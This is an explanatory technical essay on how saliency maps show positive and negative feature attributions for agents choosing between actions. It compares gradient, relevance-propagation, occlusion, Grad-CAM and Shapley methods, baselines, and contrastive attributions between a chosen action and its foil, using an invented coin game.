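# Positive and Negative Attributions in Saliency Explanations: Why an Action Was Chosen and Why Its Alternatives Were Not

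## Background: saliency maps, action scores and contrastive questions

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to a machine learning model's output. People usually draw the scores as a heat map over the input. In a photograph labelled "dog", for example, the pixels that counted most towards that label appear brightest. Researchers first used saliency maps on image classifiers, then applied them to game-playing programs and other systems that choose among actions.

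A saliency map is harder to read when a program chooses between actions. If the program moves left rather than right, a feature of the scene can matter because it supports moving left, counts against moving left, or counts against moving right. A single heat map can combine all three without distinguishing them.

### Agents and the scores they give to actions

Reinforcement learning trains a program through reward. In the standard picture, described in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an *agent* takes an *action* in an environment, receives an observation, updates its internal state and acts again. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and training looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. A *state* is the situation at one moment. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) treats a state as a set of features, each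 with a value. For an agent that plays Atari video games, a state is a short sequence of screen images.

Many agents score their possible actions. The *Q-value* of an action is the agent's estimate of the total future reward it will get if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value per action. The simplest policy takes the action with the highest Q-value.

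The *state value* measures how good it is to be in a state. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the average of the state's Q-values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the state value, which separates the value of the choice from the value of the situation. If an agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the state value equals that Q-value, so the chosen action has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative advantage.

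An invented game shows how these fit together. The agent can go left, go right or stay where it is. Four features of the state each add a fixed amount to the Q-value of each action:

| Feature | Left | Right | Stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin on the left | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Full health | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Enemy on the right | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Coin on the right | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| **Q-value** | **8** | **6** | **5** |

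The agent goes left. The state value is 8, and the advantages are 0 for Left, −2 for Right and −3 for Stay. Full health adds 5 to everything, so it raises the state value by 5 and leaves the advantages exactly as they were. (Features in a real network interact, and nobody can write down such a table for one. Here the contributions are known in advance, which makes it possible to check what a saliency method reports.)

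Other agents output a probability for each action instead of a Q-value, just as image classifiers output a probability for each class. The network first produces a *logit* for each option, a raw score that can be any number. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels, so they depend only on the differences between logits. If 8, 6 and 5 were logits, the agent would go left about 84% of the time, right about 11% and stay about 4%.

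### Three families of saliency method

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) classes saliency maps as local explanations, because each map explains one action in one state by highlighting the parts of the state that contributed to it. The map is a picture of a list of numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes feature attribution as dividing the credit or blame for one prediction among the input features. The prediction must be a single number, so if a model has several outputs, someone has to choose one, typically the logit of one class. For an agent that has just gone left, the natural choice is the score of Left.

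Assigning credit also requires a *baseline*, the reference input or replacement value that represents a feature's absence. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices, including all zeros, the average of the data, random training examples and a blurred copy of the image. In the coin game, a missing feature simply adds nothing. Absence is harder to represent on a real game screen, because painting over a coin in black leaves a patch that the network may process like a hole in the floor.

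**Gradients.** In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel, which takes a single backward pass through the network. Each derivative is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Their argument starts from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the gradient supplies the weights. Their map shows the derivative's absolute value, so it omits the sign. Wang and colleagues applied the method to an agent playing Enduro, an Atari driving game, whose network had separate branches for state value and advantage. The state-value map highlighted the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the score display. The advantage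 map showed little on an empty road but responded when a car was immediately in front, which is when steering matters. They show only two moments of play, but the contrast is what one would expect from the definitions of state value and advantage.

A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and in a deep network it can be very noisy. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) tracked a classifier's score for "barbell" over consecutive video frames of a weightlifter and found that the gradient changed much faster than the score. One remedy, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from the baseline. The resulting attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

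Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output score as "relevance" and pass it back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. The total relevance must stay the same at every layer. In one version of the method, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions to its activation. Positive relevance at a pixel is evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it.

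Different attributions can add up to the same total, as Bach and colleagues show with a counterexample that is easy to repeat in the coin game. The 6 points of Right come from full health (+5), the enemy (−4) and the coin on the right (+5). A rule that divided the 6 points according to the absolute size of each contribution would give the features about 2.1, 1.7 and 2.1, and the enemy would appear as a reason for going right. Giving each feature its own contribution also adds up to 6, and it keeps the minus sign on the enemy.

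A perturbation method changes or removes part of the input and records what happens to the output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered one portion of an image after another with a grey square to see whether the classifier was locating the object or relying on the surroundings. The attribution of a patch is the score on the intact image minus the score with the patch covered, so it is positive if covering the patch lowers the score. The method needs no access to the network's internals, which is why Gajcin and Dusparic call it model-agnostic and gradient methods model-specific. Samek and colleagues note that covering a patch can introduce visual artefacts, and that some researchers fill the gap with plausible image content instead of grey. Covering one feature at a time can also miss effects that depend on several features together. Methods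 based on Shapley values, an idea from game theory, address this by considering many combinations of covered features.

In the coin game, all these methods give the same attributions for Left: +3 for the coin on the left, +5 for full health, and 0 for the enemy and the coin on the right. This assumes that the rule for passing relevance back assigns each feature its own contribution. The methods agree because each Q-value is a plain sum, but they often disagree on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a heat map means little unless those assumptions are stated with it.

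### Facts, foils and the question behind "why"

Someone who watches the agent go left will probably ask why it went left, not what contributed to the score of Left. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, Miller (2017) argues that such questions are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. He uses the philosopher Lipton's terms for the two parts of the question "why P rather than Q?". P is the *fact*, the thing that happened, and Q is the *foil*, the alternative that did not.

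People usually leave the foil unstated. In Miller's example, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", the foil could be leaving the door closed, opening the window, or letting Michael open the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well. According to Miller, people tend to ask about events they did not expect, and the foil is then what they had expected.

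When a why-question leaves its contrast unstated, listeners have to work it out. Sometimes the stress helps. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding and colleagues (2025) give the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?", whose meaning depends on whether the stress falls on "Adam" or "apple". Sometimes the listener gets the contrast wrong, or pretends to. In an often-told, probably apocryphal story, someone asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and he replies, "That's where the money is." He explains why he robs banks rather than other places, but the question was why he commits robbery at all.

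Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how people infer the foil, the alternative that a questioner has in mind. They gave 200 participants 15 short stories with three possible answers each. One group read what a character did, saw somebody ask why, and picked the foil. Other groups judged what could happen next, what would be closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. The choice of foil correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82), compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. The exact differences should be treated with some caution because these measures overlap a good deal and the experimenters chose the options. Still, what could have happened instead remained the best predictor when all three measures were included in one model.

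When a user asks only "why?", a program that explains an agent's actions must also infer the foil, the alternative the user has in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg also tested four language models on the stories. Llama-3.1-70B matched the most common human choice of foil in 12 of the 15 stories and GPT-5.2 in 10. Two much smaller models matched it in 6 and 5, which is close to chance.

Miller reports an objection from Van Bouwel and Weber that not every why-question has a foil. Some are about a plain fact, and someone who is merely curious may want the whole chain of causes, with no rival outcome in mind. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes "why this rather than that?", where only one of the two could have happened, from "why this here, when something else happened there?", which compares two situations. The actions open to an agent at a single moment fit the "rather than" form, since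 taking one rules out the others. "Why left now, when it went right a moment ago?" is a question of the second kind because it compares two moments.

A foil is also different from a *counterfactual explanation*, which Gajcin and Dusparic describe as a change to the input that would have produced a different output. In the counterfactual explanation "Without the enemy, it would have gone right", the foil is "right".

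Suppose an onlooker sees the agent go left, away from the more valuable coin, and asks why. The obvious alternative is Right. A saliency map for the score of Left shows positive contributions from the coin on the left and full health, and leaves the enemy blank. The map is accurate for that score, because Left is worth 8 with or without the enemy. But without the enemy, the score of Right would rise from 6 to 10, and the agent would go right.

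## What positive and negative attributions mean

A plus or minus sign in a saliency map always refers to one particular output, which is why the enemy is blank in the map for Left. The sign also depends on the baseline and on how the method divides up the joint effects of several features.

The signed attribution of a feature is the part of *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*) that the method's rule assigns to that feature, where *f* is the explained output, *x* is the actual input and *x′* is the baseline. A positive attribution means that, under this rule, changing the feature from its baseline value to its actual value raises the output, and a negative attribution means that the change lowers it. Under many rules the attributions add up to the whole difference, a property that Sarpong and Commey call completeness.

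"The enemy has an attribution of −4" is therefore an incomplete statement. The full statement is that the enemy lowers the score of Right by 4 compared with the same state without the enemy. The sharing rule does not affect this value, because the enemy's effect does not depend on the other features. When features do interact, changing the sharing rule or the baseline can turn a negative attribution positive.

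### Evidence about the chosen action and about its rivals

A feature can be evidence for the action taken, evidence against it, evidence for a rival or evidence against a rival. The coin game has examples of three of these:

| Relation to the choice of Left | Example | Map for Left | Map for Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence for the action taken | Coin on the left | +3 | 0 |
| Evidence against the action taken | None | | |
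| Evidence for a rival | Coin on the right | 0 | +5 |
| Evidence against a rival | Enemy on the right | 0 | −4 |

The map for Left has no negative entries, even though the coin on the right adds 5 to the score of Right, more than any coin adds to Left. Something in the scene can therefore favour a different action without appearing as a negative entry.

For a negative entry to appear, the game would need something that makes going left worse, such as a puddle on the left that takes 1 point off Left's score. The puddle would appear as −1 in the map for Left. It would make Left less attractive relative to both Right and Stay, but the −1 would not be support for Right, whose score would stay at 6.

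Readers can misread positive entries in a similar way. The largest entry in the map for Left is the +5 for full health, which all three actions share. It raises the score of Left but gives the agent no reason to prefer Left to the other two actions.

These distinctions disappear when there are only two outcomes on one scale. If a chess program estimates White's chance of winning and counts the remainder as Black's, anything that lowers one raises the other by the same amount. An agent that scores three actions separately has no such scale. (Softmax probabilities reintroduce some of the coupling, since a feature that raises only the logit of Right also lowers the probability of Left.)

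### What common methods do with the sign

The map for Right is a better test of a method than the map for Left, because it should contain a negative entry. The table lists each method's attribution for the enemy, which is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent.

| Method | What the method computes for a feature | Enemy in the map for Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | Score with the feature minus score without it | −4 |
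| Gradient times input | Derivative of the score, times the feature's value | −4 |
| Integrated gradients | Average derivative between baseline and input, times the feature's change | −4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Share of the relevance passed back to the feature | −4 |
| LIME | The feature's coefficient in a linear model fitted to partly masked inputs | −4 |
| Shapley value | Average change when the feature joins the others, over all orders of joining | −4 |
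| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of a layer's activations, with negative sums set to zero | 0 |
| Absolute change | Size of the change in score | 4 |
| Squared change | Square of the change in score | 16 |

Signed attribution methods report negative contributions, but some variants weaken them. In layer-wise relevance propagation, suppose a neuron receives +5 from one input and −4 from another, and has 1 unit of relevance to pass back. The basic proportional rule gives the inputs +5 and −4. A variant called the γ-rule amplifies positive contributions. If it doubles them, the inputs get 10/6 and −4/6, or about +1.7 and −0.7. Both results add up to 1, but the γ-rule removes most of the negative attribution.

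The basic rule inflates relevance values when a neuron's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are +5 and −4.9, their total is only 0.1, and dividing by it turns 1 unit of relevance into +50 and −49. Sarpong and Commey describe the usual fix, which is to add a small constant to the denominator. Strong colours of both signs next to each other in a relevance map can mean either strong opposing evidence or division by a number close to zero.

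Grad-CAM drops negative evidence by design. It works on feature maps, which are grids of activations from a convolutional layer, usually the last one. It weights each feature map by the average derivative of the explained score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and replaces every negative sum with zero. Suppose one feature map responds to coins and has a weight of +5, and another responds to enemies and has a weight of −4. In the Grad-CAM map for the action Right, the coin's position shows 5 and the enemy's position shows 0, the same as empty floor. If the coin and the enemy fall into the same cell of the grid, the cell shows 1, which looks like weak support.

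Methods that report the size of a change, or its square, still show that the enemy matters but lose the direction of its effect. Squaring also distorts the proportions. The coin on the right and the enemy have effects of size 5 and 4, but the squares are 25 and 16. An unsigned map can show which parts of a screen an agent uses, but not whether the agent went left because of the enemy or in spite of it.

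The result also depends on when a method discards the sign. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. If a pixel's gradient is +1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0, while the average of the absolute values is 1. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. The average of absolute values is not the gradient of any such model, so it is hard to say what the map measures beyond general sensitivity.

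RISE, a perturbation method that masks random parts of the input many times, can give a positive number to negative evidence. It assigns each feature the average score over the runs in which that feature stayed visible. If each feature in the coin game is visible half of the time, RISE's map for Right contains 3 for the coin on the left, 5.5 for full health, 1 for the enemy and 5.5 for the coin on the right. The enemy's entry is positive even though the enemy lowers Right's score by 4 points. The map's neutral level is 3, the average score over all runs, so only entries below 3 are evidence against Right. Subtracting 3 from each entry gives 0, +2.5, −2 and +2.5, which are half the true contributions with the correct signs.

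Even when a method calculates the sign of an attribution, a figure may not show it. In a figure comparing explanations of handwritten digits, *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) coloured layer-wise relevance red or yellow where it was positive and blue where it was negative. For LIME, it used red for positive and white for neutral, with no colour for negative coefficients.

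### How the baseline changes the sign

Suppose an action's score includes 2 points for each point of the agent's health, which ranges from 0 to 100 and is currently 60. Health contributes 120 − 0 = +120 relative to a baseline of 0, and 120 − 200 = −80 relative to a baseline of 100. Both numbers are correct, since +120 is what the agent's current health adds to the score and −80 is what the damage it has taken removes.

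The gradient is +2 whichever baseline is used, because one more point of health would always raise the score by 2. The sign of a raw gradient therefore means something different from the sign of an attribution. The gradient's sign shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the score, not whether the current value is high or low.

Gradient times input has no stated baseline, but multiplying by the input makes zero the reference point. If the programmer had stored health as the difference from full health, 60 would become −40 and the product would be −80 instead of +120, even though the agent would behave identically. The same happens with images when a program subtracts the average brightness from every pixel before passing the image to the network. Zero then means average brightness instead of black, and gradient times input changes sign for every pixel darker than average.

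Integrated gradients gives zero attribution to any feature whose value equals its baseline value, because the method multiplies by the difference between the two. With a black baseline, a black enemy would therefore not appear in the saliency map, however much it affected the agent.

Computing Shapley values also requires choosing what replaces the missing features. An *interventional* version fills in reference values regardless of the rest of the state. A *conditional* version averages over the states that occur with the remaining features. Suppose the agent has usually seen coins on the left together with enemies on the right. The conditional version would give the coin on the left a negative attribution for Right, because seeing that coin makes an enemy there more likely. The interventional version would give it zero, since the network does not use the coin on the left when it scores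 Right.

Researchers disagree about which version is better. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues object that the conditional version confuses association with causation, while Aas and colleagues object that the interventional version evaluates the model on inputs that never occur. The interventional sign is easier to interpret if the aim is to find out what an agent's network computes, but the objection about unrealistic inputs still applies to it and to occlusion.

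### Features that work together

The sharing rule makes no difference in the coin game, since every feature there has a fixed effect. In another invented game, the agent may be carrying a heavy key (*x*₁ = 1) and there may be a locked door ahead (*x*₂ = 1). The score of going forward is

*Q* = −*x*₁ + 3*x*₁*x*₂.

The baseline is a state with neither the key nor the door, where the score is 0. The key alone lowers the score by 1 point because it slows the agent down, and the door alone has no effect. When both are present, their interaction adds 3 points to these individual effects, so the score is 2.

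| Sharing rule | Key | Door | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add the key, then the door | −1 | +3 | 2 |
| Add the door, then the key | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove each feature from the complete state (occlusion) | +2 | +3 | 5 |
| Shapley value | +0.5 | +1.5 | 2 |
| LIME, halving an input's weight for each feature masked | +1 | +2 | 3 |

The key counts against going forward if it is added before the door, and in favour if it is added afterwards. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving +0.5. Integrated gradients also give +0.5 here, because the derivative with respect to the key rises from −1 to +2 along the straight path from the baseline and averages 0.5. Occlusion removes each feature from the complete state, so it counts the whole joint effect for both the key and the door, and its attributions add up to 5 instead of 2. LIME's result depends on how heavily it weights inputs that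 resemble the original. With equal weights, it would also be +0.5 for the key.

The choice of baseline can remove the disagreement. If the baseline state already contains the door, only the key differs between the two states, and every rule that satisfies completeness must give the key +2. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function *x*₁*x*₂ at (1, 1). Integrated gradients give each feature one half from a baseline of (0, 0), but give everything to *x*₂ from a baseline of (1, 0).

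One solution is to report the joint effect separately. The Shapley–Taylor interaction index, which Sarpong and Commey describe as an extension of Shapley values to groups of features, would assign −1 to the key, 0 to the door and +3 to the pair. This describes the game much better than +0.5 and +1.5 because it still shows the negative effect of carrying the key. However, the index does not scale well to images. A screen divided into 100 patches has 4,950 pairs, and a heat map has no obvious place to show them.

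Positive and negative effects can also cancel completely. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) discusses a model with two binary features. If *x*₁ is 1, the output is 1 regardless of *x*₂. If *x*₁ is 0, the output is 1.5 when *x*₂ is 1 and −0.5 when *x*₂ is 0. The paper explains the output at (1, 1), starting from the model's average output over all four inputs, 0.75.

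Learning that *x*₁ is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, a gain of 0.25. If *x*₂ is already known to be 1, the expected output is 1.25, and learning *x*₁ lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The two changes average to zero, so *x*₁ gets a Shapley value of zero, even though *x*₁ = 1 fixes the output at 1. *x*₂ gets +0.25. A zero in a map of Shapley values can therefore mean either that a feature has no effect or that its effects in different contexts cancel.

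### A chess pawn with a negative value

Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, found a negative attribution that a chess player can check by eye. Spinnato used SHAP, a widely used tool for estimating Shapley values, to divide a chess engine's evaluation of a position among the pieces on the board. He first converted the evaluation into the probability that White wins, so a positive attribution means a piece helps White. The baseline is a board with only the two kings, a draw with a value of 0.5.

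In one position where Black is winning, a white pawn on f4 gets a negative attribution, meaning that it lowers White's chances. Spinnato's web post of the same title explains that the pawn blocks White's rook, and that without it White would be checkmating Black. Unlike a fixed table of piece values, which would always count a pawn as an asset, the signed attribution depends on where the pawn stands.

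The sign also depends on how Spinnato represents the pawn's absence. In this position it is White's turn, and removing the pawn puts Black's king in check from the rook. The rules of chess don't allow one side to be in check when it is the other side's turn. Spinnato's program handles an illegal position by switching the turn, which here leaves Black checkmated. If the position is still illegal after the switch, the program scores it as a draw. These choices are sensible, and the chess explanation for the minus sign is convincing, but the comparison behind it changes whose turn it is as well as removing the pawn.

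Spinnato warns against reading a piece's attribution as the effect of removing that piece from the board. In a simpler position, with two white rooks against a black queen, removing one rook lowers White's chances from 50% to 27.7%. The rook's Shapley value averages that drop with the effects of removing the rook from boards where other pieces are also missing. The f4 pawn's value is the same kind of average, and Spinnato notes that White delivers checkmate in several of the boards without the pawn.

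Kings never get an attribution, because the engine cannot evaluate a board without them. In one of Spinnato's examples, the best move is a king move, but the map shows no attribution for the king. The attributions also explain the value of the whole position, which corresponds to an agent's state value, and not why the engine prefers one move to another.

### Features whose absence matters

A negative attribution belongs to a feature that is present and lowers the output. This differs from what Dhurandhar and colleagues call a *pertinent negative*, a feature whose absence is necessary for the result. They take the idea from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia. If the patient has no sputum or chills, the doctor will probably diagnose flu. The missing symptoms are pertinent negatives that support the diagnosis. A *pertinent positive* is a minimal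 set of present features that is enough by itself to produce the result.

Their main image example is a handwritten 3. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line near the top, absent from the image. If someone drew it in, the network would classify the digit as a 5.

To find pertinent negatives, Dhurandhar and colleagues search for a small addition to the image that changes the predicted class. The quantity they minimise includes the score of the original class minus that of its strongest rival, so the search favours additions that push the original class below another class. Other terms keep the addition small and confined to few pixels. An optional term keeps the altered image realistic by penalising images that an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct typical images, cannot reproduce well. The search for pertinent positives is similar, but it only deletes parts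 of the image and looks for the smallest remainder that the network still assigns to the original class.

An ordinary attribution can easily miss a pertinent negative. Suppose the coin game sometimes includes a shield that makes the enemy harmless, but the current state has none. With a shield, the score of Right would rise from 6 to 10 and the agent would go right, so the missing shield is a pertinent negative for Left. If the baseline also has no shield, the shield feature has the same value in both states, so its attribution is zero for every action. For the same reason, integrated gradients with a black baseline give zero attribution to the black background where the missing line of the 5 would go.

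Using pertinent negatives still requires deciding what counts as absent. For white digits on a black background, Dhurandhar and colleagues treat a pixel value of zero as absence. For colour photographs, they suggest using the most common or the median pixel value, which amounts to choosing a baseline.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also argue that pertinent negatives are more useful than negative attributions. They say they believe that someone who asks why an image is a 3 wants the evidence for that answer, and that evidence against it is secondary. This is plausible for a diagnosis that nobody disputes, but less plausible for someone checking whether an agent took a danger into account, since the danger may be the evidence against the action.

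### Contrastive explanations in formal logic

Researchers who explain models with formal logic also use "contrastive", but for sets of features instead of numbers. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) distinguishes *abductive* explanations, which answer "Why?", from *contrastive* explanations, which answer "Why not?".

Létoffé and colleagues define an abductive explanation as a set of features that guarantees the prediction as long as they keep their values, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a set of features for which at least one combination of new values changes the prediction while all other features stay fixed. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no feature can be left out.

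Suppose each of the four features in the coin game can only be present or absent. There are two contrastive explanations for going left. One contains only the enemy, because without it Right would score 10. The other contains only the coin on the left, because without it Left would drop to 5 while Right stayed at 6. The only abductive explanation contains both features. When both are present, Left always scores highest, whether or not the other two features are present.

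| Feature | Attribution for Left | In a contrastive explanation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin on the left | +3 | Yes |
| Full health | +5 | No |
| Enemy on the right | 0 | Yes |
| Coin on the right | 0 | No |

The enemy now appears in the explanation, and full health no longer does. Pertinent positives would give yet another explanation, the coin on the left alone, because when it is the only feature in the game, Left scores 3 and the other actions score 0. The enemy is unnecessary there because the coin on the right is missing too. An abductive explanation has to hold for every combination of the remaining features, including those in which the coin on the right is present.

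Létoffé and colleagues call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no abductive explanation, which implies that it belongs to no contrastive one. They consider it a flaw that SHAP can assign importance to irrelevant features. In their two-feature model, *x*₂ gets +0.25 although it cannot change the output when *x*₁ is 1. In a larger example, an irrelevant feature gets −0.5, the largest score in absolute value, while the only relevant feature gets 0.

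In their survey, Sarpong and Commey hold that attributions computed under different assumptions answer different questions, which suggests a milder interpretation. Knowing *x*₂ does change the expected output when *x*₁ is unknown, and SHAP measures this change. But a person who sees −0.5 on a heat map will probably think that changing the feature would change the result, and the criticism is justified when the value is read that way.

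Their alternative keeps the Shapley formula but gives a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not. In the coin game, the coin on the left and the enemy each get one half, and the other two features get zero. Irrelevant features always get zero. No score can be negative, because adding a feature can never destroy a guarantee. The coin that makes Left attractive and the enemy that makes Right unattractive therefore receive the same score.

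The change makes a large practical difference. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under the two kinds of score on 11 datasets, measuring overlap from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical rankings). The average ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits. For complex models, their program checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs, so a feature that looks irrelevant may matter on other inputs.

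The formal definition requires only that the prediction can change, not that it can change to a particular foil. In the coin game, both contrastive explanations happen to lead to Right, so neither answers the question "why not Stay?" No set of these four features could answer it, because Left scores at least as high as Stay in every combination.

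## Attributing the difference between two actions

To explain why the agent went left rather than right, a program can attribute the gap between the two scores instead of either score alone. If *s*(*a*) is the score of the action taken and *s*(*b*) is the score of the foil, the *contrastive attribution* of a feature is its share of

*s*(*a*) − *s*(*b*).

The choice of baseline and sharing rule matters as much as before, because only the output being explained has changed. In the coin game, a feature's share of the difference is its contribution to Left minus its contribution to the foil.

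| Feature | Left | Right | Left over Right | Left over Stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin on the left | +3 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Full health | +5 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Enemy on the right | 0 | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| Coin on the right | 0 | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **8** | **6** | **2** | **3** |

Full health has zero attribution in the difference because it helps every action equally. The enemy, which was blank in the map for Left, now has the largest positive entry, and the coin on the right has a negative entry.

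The enemy takes 4 points off Right, the foil. Subtracting a negative number gives a positive one, so evidence against the foil appears as positive. The positive entry means only that the enemy counts in favour of Left over Right, but it is easy to misread as a sign that the enemy attracts the agent.

The coin on the left gets +3 because it raises Left, and the enemy gets +4 because it lowers Right, but the contrastive map does not show this difference. A zero is also ambiguous, since the feature may affect neither action or both equally. Printing the separate maps for Left and Right next to the contrastive one restores the missing information.

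Because effects add up in this game, the entries also show which removals would change the choice. Left leads Right by 2 points, so removing either the coin on the left (+3) or the enemy (+4) would put Right ahead. The same two features form the contrastive explanations in formal logic. The contrastive map also shows why Stay was not chosen, which the formal explanations could not. The coin on the left accounts for all of Left's 3-point lead over Stay, so the two actions would tie without it.

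Swapping the fact and the foil reverses every sign. Adding the map for Left over Right to the map for Right over Stay gives the map for Left over Stay. For an agent with 18 actions, 17 maps that compare one fixed action with each of the others are therefore enough to work out the maps for all 153 pairs.

### From pairs of actions to probabilities

If an agent turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax, the log probability of an action already includes a comparison with every alternative. By the definition of the softmax,

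log *p*(*a*) = *s*(*a*) − log Σ exp *s*(*b*),

where the sum runs over all actions *b*, including *a* itself. Taking the gradient gives

∇ log *p*(*a*) = ∇*s*(*a*) − Σ *p*(*b*) ∇*s*(*b*).

The probabilities add up to 1, so ∇*s*(*a*) can go inside the sum:

∇ log *p*(*a*) = Σ *p*(*b*) [∇*s*(*a*) − ∇*s*(*b*)].

The gradient of the log probability is therefore the average of the pairwise contrasts between *a* and each action *b*, weighted by the probability of *b*. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the same gradient for image classifiers in terms of all the logits.

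In the coin game, the probabilities of Left, Right and Stay are about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Gradient times input gives the coin on the left an attribution of 0.114 × 3 + 0.042 × 3, or about +0.47. The enemy affects only the comparison with Right, so it gets 0.114 × 4, or about +0.46. The coin on the right gets −0.57 and full health gets 0. These attributions are small because 84% of the weight falls on the comparison of Left with itself, which is zero.

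These values add up to about 0.35, but the log probability of Left rises by 0.93 from the baseline. With no features present, all three actions score 0 and Left has a probability of one third. Integrated gradients account for the full 0.93, attributing about +1.16 to the coin on the left, +0.92 to the enemy and −1.15 to the coin on the right. The two methods agreed on the raw scores, but they differ here because the softmax is nonlinear.

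The gradient of the probability *p*(*a*) is *p*(*a*) times the gradient of its logarithm, so at a single input the maps from the two gradients look the same after rescaling. This fits a comparison by Lerma and Lucas, who could barely see a difference between the two maps for Grad-CAM. They did see a difference for a variant that accumulates gradients along a path, where *p*(*a*) changes from step to step.

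Both maps fade as the agent becomes certain. If Left scored 18 instead of 8, its probability would be about 0.99999 and the enemy's attribution would fall to about 0.00002, even though the enemy would still lower Right's score by 4 points. Lerma and Lucas therefore suggest that methods prone to this problem, such as Grad-CAM, may do better with logits, but a single action's logit does not show how that action compares with the alternatives.

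*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) proposes a contrast that avoids the fading. It subtracts a weighted average of the other options' attributions from the attribution for *a*. The weights come from a softmax over the other options only, so they always add up to 1. For Left, the weights are 0.73 on Right and 0.27 on Stay, which gives +3 for the coin on the left, 0 for full health, +2.9 for the enemy and −3.7 for the coin on the right. These values equal the gradient-times-input values for log *p*(Left), each divided by 1 − *p*(Left).

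Gradient methods can therefore compute the weighted contrast with a single backward pass, starting from the probability instead of the logit. Wang and Wang warn that users often confuse the two starting points. PyTorch classifiers usually leave out the final softmax, so a method designed to explain probabilities can end up explaining logits without anyone noticing.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value has no such probabilities. Deriving them with a softmax would require choosing how sharply to separate the Q-values, and the weights would depend on that choice, which isn't needed when contrasting two Q-values directly.

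### When two maps can be subtracted

Subtracting one action's map from the other's gives the map of the difference if the method is *linear* in the explained output, meaning that its map for *f* − *g* is always its map for *f* minus its map for *g*. Gradients, gradient times input and occlusion have this property. Integrated gradients and Shapley values also have it if both maps use the same baseline. LIME has it if it uses the same masked inputs, sample weights and selected features for both scores.

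Further processing can break the equality, as in the coin game example of choosing Left over Right. Each cell lists the values for the left coin, full health, the enemy and the right coin, in that order.

| Processing of each map | Map for Left minus map for Right | Map of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | +3, 0, +4, −5 | +3, 0, +4, −5 |
| Absolute values | +3, 0, −4, −5 | 3, 0, 4, 5 |
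| Squares | +9, 0, −16, −25 | 9, 0, 16, 25 |
| Negative values set to zero | +3, 0, 0, −5 | 3, 0, 4, 0 |
| Division by the map's total | +0.38, −0.21, +0.67, −0.83 | +1.5, 0, +2, −2.5 |

Subtracting maps of absolute values makes the enemy look like a reason against going left, when it is actually a reason for going left. Clipping each map at zero before subtracting removes the enemy, because its only effect was a negative entry in the map for Right. Clipping after subtraction keeps the enemy but removes the coin on the right, which is the strongest reason against going left. A second map, for Right over Left, would show the coin.

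Normalisation can make a feature that supports two actions equally appear to favour one of them. Full health contributes 5 points to both Left and Right, but dividing each map by its total turns it into a reason against Left, because 5 is a larger share of Right's 6 points than of Left's 8. Dividing by the largest entry avoids this problem here only because both maps happen to have a maximum of 5.

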